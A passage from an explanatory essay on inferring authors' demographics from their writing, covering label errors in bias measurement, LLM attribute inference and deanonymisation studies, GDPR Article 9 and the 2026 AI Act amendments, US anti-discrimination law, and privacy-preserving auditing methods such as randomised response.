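Age guesses were off by about ten years on average. The last figure is close to the product of the other three (0.94 × 0.69 × 0.35 = 0.227), so the errors seem to have been largely independent. A researcher who labelled these users by name would have got at least one attribute wrong for more than three quarters of them.

When predicting race, the models often confused Hispanic users with white users, and Asian users with those in the "other" category. The score that gives every group equal weight was 0.59, lower than the plain accuracy of 0.69, which suggests that the models did worse on smaller groups. There were only 263 users, so the figures for the smallest groups must be rough.

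Wrong labels also distort the measurement of bias. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be a classifier's true positive rates for two groups, let $a$ be the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and let $b$ be the share of people labelled B who really belong to A. If the mislabelled people are otherwise typical of their real group, the measured gap is

$$\big[(1-a)r_A+a\,r_B\big]-\big[(1-b)r_B+b\,r_A\big]=(1-a-b)(r_A-r_B)$$

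If 6 percent of the labels in each group were wrong, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 17.6. If 30 percent were wrong, it would appear as 8, and an auditor might decide that the system was nearly fair.

Labels guessed from writing can make the measured difference between racial groups larger, because the mislabelled people are not typical. If a dialect model labels Black authors who write in Standard American English as white, the group labelled Black consists mainly of people who write in African American English, and a detector biased against that dialect treats them worst. This may be one reason why Sap and colleagues found a larger difference between dialects than between users who had reported their own race.

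### Binary gender and fixed racial categories

Some people do not fit the available categories, and better guessing would not fix that. The Reddit search had no phrase for a non-binary person, so such a person would be either missing from the data or in the wrong group. The confusion between Hispanic and white users also comes partly from the categories, since many people are both. The association test for race uses the groups African American and European American, which are American categories and of little use for describing a writer in Mali.

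Soni and colleagues prefer continuous traits to fixed groups. They cite research that grouped Twitter users by their social networks and found several writing styles associated with each gender, and other work that represented gender as a number on a scale. A scale avoids forcing people into one of two groups, but if the score comes from writing style, a woman who writes about engineering may be scored as "masculine", which describes her less accurately than the word "woman" would.

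Crude categories are still useful for detecting discrimination that relies on them. A recruiter who rejects applicants called Jamal is reacting to the group the name suggests, whatever the applicant's own identity, so a test of that behaviour should use the perceived group as the label. To find out whether Black users get worse service, however, researchers need the users' own descriptions of themselves. Researchers should therefore state whether they used perceived or self-described identity, and offer more than two answers when they ask people directly.

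### What models infer from writing

Writing also reveals attributes that nobody has recorded. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer such attributes from comments by real Reddit users. The models' first guess at attributes such as location, income and sex was correct up to 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of using people. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, the test covered 520 profiles and eight attributes, and the best model was GPT-4, which is now long outdated. People had labelled the profiles by hand, so the result mainly shows that a model can cheaply infer what a patient reader could.

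More recent work has used private chats. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. (This is Kiran Garimella, not the Aparna Garimella of the BERT experiments.) They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to guess each user's country, gender and age band from the remaining messages. The scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The model achieved most of its success on country and gender with only the first 5 percent of a history.

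The score for country probably overstates what style and topic reveal. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, and many of the Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese.

The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with youth. It classified half of the women as men. It assigned about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis to the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A Pakistani woman who writes software might therefore keep her identity private, but an advertiser or chatbot that relied on the model's guess would treat her as an American man.

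Other recent results are much weaker. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) asked models from several companies to infer authors' demographics from the text of their posts. Claude was right about race 79 percent of the time, which is no better than always answering "white", because 79 percent of the authors were white. Accuracy was 69 percent for gender and 35 percent for ideology, compared with 54 and 31 percent for always naming the most common category. For the other six attributes, the guesses were no better than this baseline. A post contains far less information than months of conversation, which may explain much of the difference from Zaman and Garimella's results.

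Accuracy should be compared with what always guessing the most common category would achieve, but headline figures often omit this comparison. Even guesses that beat this baseline may rest on a stereotype that is right on average. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests this with texts whose style goes against the stereotype for the writer's age, and reports that six leading models misjudged age with poorly calibrated confidence. It also cites a 2025 benchmark by Berman and colleagues, on which eleven models' accuracy at attributing quotations differed systematically by the speaker's race and gender.

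### Identifying the author

Inferring that an author is a middle-aged chemist in Ohio narrows the search for their name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find the name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agents correctly identified 67 percent of the users, and about 90 percent of the names they gave were correct.

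Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most pseudonymous users because they had not tried to hide. On a harder task, matching accounts that belonged to the same people across Reddit's film communities, the system found 2.8 percent of the matches when the researchers allowed almost no errors, while the best older method found none. Even a small percentage of users is a lot of people on a large website, and someone who posts about an illness or an abusive partner under a pseudonym may have much more to lose than someone who posts about films.

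An author-modelling system could make both kinds of inference easier, because it learns a compact summary of each person's writing. Soni and colleagues provide a way to measure this effect for HU-Llama by training simple classifiers to estimate bloggers' ages and occupations from its internal vectors and from those of the original Llama.

| Model | Age (correlation) | Occupation (F1) |
|---|---|---|
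| Llama, separate texts | 0.826 | 47.5 |
| Llama, texts joined by author | 0.853 | 53.6 |
| HU-Llama, texts joined by author | 0.858 | 54.7 |

The author training added little. An ordinary Llama model already encoded most of the information about age, and most of the gain on occupation came from joining a person's texts together. Withholding author models therefore does little to prevent profiling by someone who has the texts and any good language model. The larger privacy risk comes from collecting and storing each person's texts, which every method based on author history requires.

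### How author-modelling researchers handle the risk

Soni and colleagues' 2024 comparison of individual and group context used Facebook posts from users who had consented to research. An agreement with the data's owners limited what the team could share, and they released their code but not the models they had trained on those posts. They also released two datasets, one of customer reviews and one of tweets, that they describe as containing no sensitive information.

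The description is questionable for the tweets. Each is labelled with its author's position on a subject such as atheism, abortion or Hillary Clinton, and European law treats political opinions and religious beliefs as sensitive. The harm of sharing these opinions is probably small, because the people who wrote the tweets had already posted them publicly. But the example shows that researchers can overlook a sensitive attribute when it is the label their model predicts rather than a fact about the author's group.

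For the 2026 paper, Soni and colleagues assembled a much larger collection, with more than 150,000 authors, for release to other researchers. They removed identifiers, left out explicit attributes and checked the result by hand. These steps prevent the most obvious leaks, but they don't make the authors anonymous in any strong sense. The collection keeps each person's texts together, which is the kind of material Lermen and colleagues' agents worked from, and many of the original posts are still online under the authors' usernames.

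Other teams have limited the research itself. Lermen and colleagues did not test their agents on truly pseudonymous Reddit or Hacker News accounts, and did not publish the agents or their instructions. Zaman and Garimella recorded the caste of 212 Indian volunteers but did not ask the model to guess it, because they feared making automated caste profiling look legitimate. That choice was defensible, but it means the study does not show whether a chatbot company could infer Indian users' caste.

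### Whether leaving out labels protects people

Leaving out labels does protect people in one respect. A stored list of users' sexual orientations can leak, a government can demand it, and a new owner of the company can find another use for it. Without the list, an attacker has to infer each user's orientation, which takes effort and produces errors.

When an attribute is uncommon, most of the people a classifier flags may not have it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are gay, and a classifier correctly flags 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the others. It then flags 45 users who are gay and 95 who are not, so only about a third of its positive guesses are right. These errors give the 45 some protection, since they can plausibly deny the guess, but in a country that persecutes gay people they also put the 95 in danger.

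Missing labels do little to stop the company that runs the model from inferring sensitive attributes. The company has users' histories, and Zaman and Garimella's results show that deleting users' explicit statements about themselves leaves much of the information in place. The claim that a model does not use sensitive attributes should therefore rest on tests of its behaviour and of what others can recover from it, rather than on a list of the fields that the developer left out of the training data, which is weak evidence.

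### European data protection law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, generally prohibits processing data "revealing" a person's race, ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age, the attributes that author-modelling research uses most, are not on the list. A company still needs a legal basis for using them, as it does for any personal data, but it does not need to meet one of Article 9's exceptions.

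One exception is explicit consent for a specified purpose. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* summarises others, including data that the person has manifestly made public, substantial public interest, and research with safeguards. A blogger whose profile says "Catholic" has made her religion public, but that is much harder to argue when a model infers it from her recipes and holidays.

Because of the word "revealing", the ban covers some inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a Lithuanian case, that publishing the name of someone's partner can amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers can deduce that person's orientation from the name. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to author histories, since almost any long history would allow some sensitive inference.

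The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a permission to process special categories of data to correct bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a broader permission, Article 4a, and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models, so it can apply to a chatbot or an abuse detector.

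Processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For systems that are not high-risk, and for companies that only use high-risk ones, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. In every case, six conditions apply:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the company applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
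3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The company's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition means a developer should try methods that need no labels before collecting data on anyone's race. The fourth is awkward for outside auditors, who may have to bring their tests to the company instead of receiving its data. A developer can meet the fifth with balanced training or adversarial removal, but hardly with Han and colleagues' gated model, because it needs a label for every new writer.

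The permission also took effect before many of the duties it supports. The main requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias in training data, now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For other systems, Article 4a allows a company to collect sensitive data to look for bias but does not require it to look.

While the law was being drafted, the EU's data protection authorities advised in January 2026 that the permission should keep its requirement of strict necessity, with a clearly limited scope, the National Law Review reported. The final text contains that requirement. Members of the European Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

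A separate proposal to change the GDPR is not yet law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expected to agree its own in February. The governments want to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", with a right to object. They rejected the European Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, but they want new rules on pseudonymised data. If these rules made it easier to train on author histories without consent, research on author modelling would become simpler and the people in the data would have less control.

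### United States law

European law mainly restricts the collection of sensitive data, but in the United States the greater legal risk is often using a protected trait to change a decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment, and since 1991 it has expressly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The separate thresholds for each group that Lipton and colleagues defended would therefore probably be unlawful in an automated hiring test.

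The Supreme Court made a related distinction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The court ruled that the city could not do this without strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for discrimination. But it said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

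This distinction favours corrections made during training. A developer who balances the training data and then applies the same model to everyone can argue that this is part of designing a fair test. A system that takes each applicant's race as an input and adjusts the score in response is much harder to defend. Courts have not settled how the distinction applies to language models, and a claimant could still argue that race influenced the design. Measuring error rates by group, without changing anyone's result, carries the least legal risk.

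US law also recognises "disparate impact", under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. This gives companies a reason to measure disparities. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules. The order could not repeal the statute, and individuals can still sue employers, but it weakened companies' incentive to measure disparities.

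US rules require mortgage lenders to record applicants' race and sex, but generally forbid lenders to ask about either for many other kinds of consumer loan. To look for discrimination in car loans, federal regulators therefore had to estimate borrowers' race from surnames and addresses. Officials still assigned borrowers a race, but less accurately than if lenders had been allowed to ask.

### The measurement dilemma

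The strongest argument for collecting sensitive data is that an average can hide a large disparity between groups. Suppose a model is 95 percent accurate for a majority that makes up 80 percent of its users, and 70 percent accurate for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. Without group labels, neither the company nor its critics can find the 25-point gap, and the affected users see only their own results.

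The argument against collecting sensitive labels is that they also make profiling easier. A company that knows which users are Muslim can check that its abuse detector treats them fairly, but it can also sell advertisers access to them or give the list to the police. Even if the company collects the labels with good intentions, a later owner may use them differently. Soni and colleagues warn of profiling but also suggest, in the same paper, inferring authors' age and gender from their texts to balance training data.

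Measuring a disparity takes far fewer labels than personalising a service, so the dilemma is less severe than it looks. In the example above, 400 volunteers from each group would be enough to estimate the 25-point gap with a margin of error of about 5 points. The company could pay the volunteers, ask them to describe themselves, run the test and delete the answers, without labelling its other users. This is the best starting point for most companies because the volunteers consent and their data is used only for auditing.

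Consent to the collection of sensitive attributes has limits. People with the most to fear from exposure are the least likely to volunteer, so the sample may miss the people the model treats worst. Consent to an audit also doesn't cover later uses, such as training a model to recognise the group. Consent is hardly voluntary if someone has to give it to get a job or an account.

A technique called randomised response could help people who don't trust the company. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each person secretly uses a random device, such as two coins, and gives the true answer with a probability of 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. If $\pi$ is the true share of the group and $\lambda$ the share of "yes" answers, then

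$$\lambda=\tfrac34\pi+\tfrac14(1-\pi),\qquad \pi=2\lambda-\tfrac12$$

If 30 percent say yes, the estimated true share is 10 percent. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the error rate is known, so an auditor can also correct a measured gap for the wrong labels. When attributes are inferred from names, the auditor usually has to guess the error rate. The drawback is that, for a group of this size, the method needs about nine times as many people to be as precise as a direct question.

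Local processing is another way to protect people. Soni and colleagues point out that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters can run on hardware that the user or an institution controls, so users need not send their personal history to a large company. This suits a writing assistant that adapts to its owner's dialect. It does not help with auditing unless users agree to send back results, because the company otherwise never learns whom its model serves badly. It also does not stop someone from running the same small model on other people's posts.

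Some tests and remedies need no personal labels. An auditor can write the same request in two dialects or with two names and compare the replies, as Törnberg did, without knowing anything about real users. Training on text with learners' errors works without identifying any learner, and DAFair uses short descriptions of groups instead of labelled authors. These methods are the easiest to justify under the EU's requirement to try other data first. But the auditor must decide in advance which differences to test, and artificial dialect may miss features of real writing. A small audit with volunteers can check whether a label-free method worked for the people it was meant to help.
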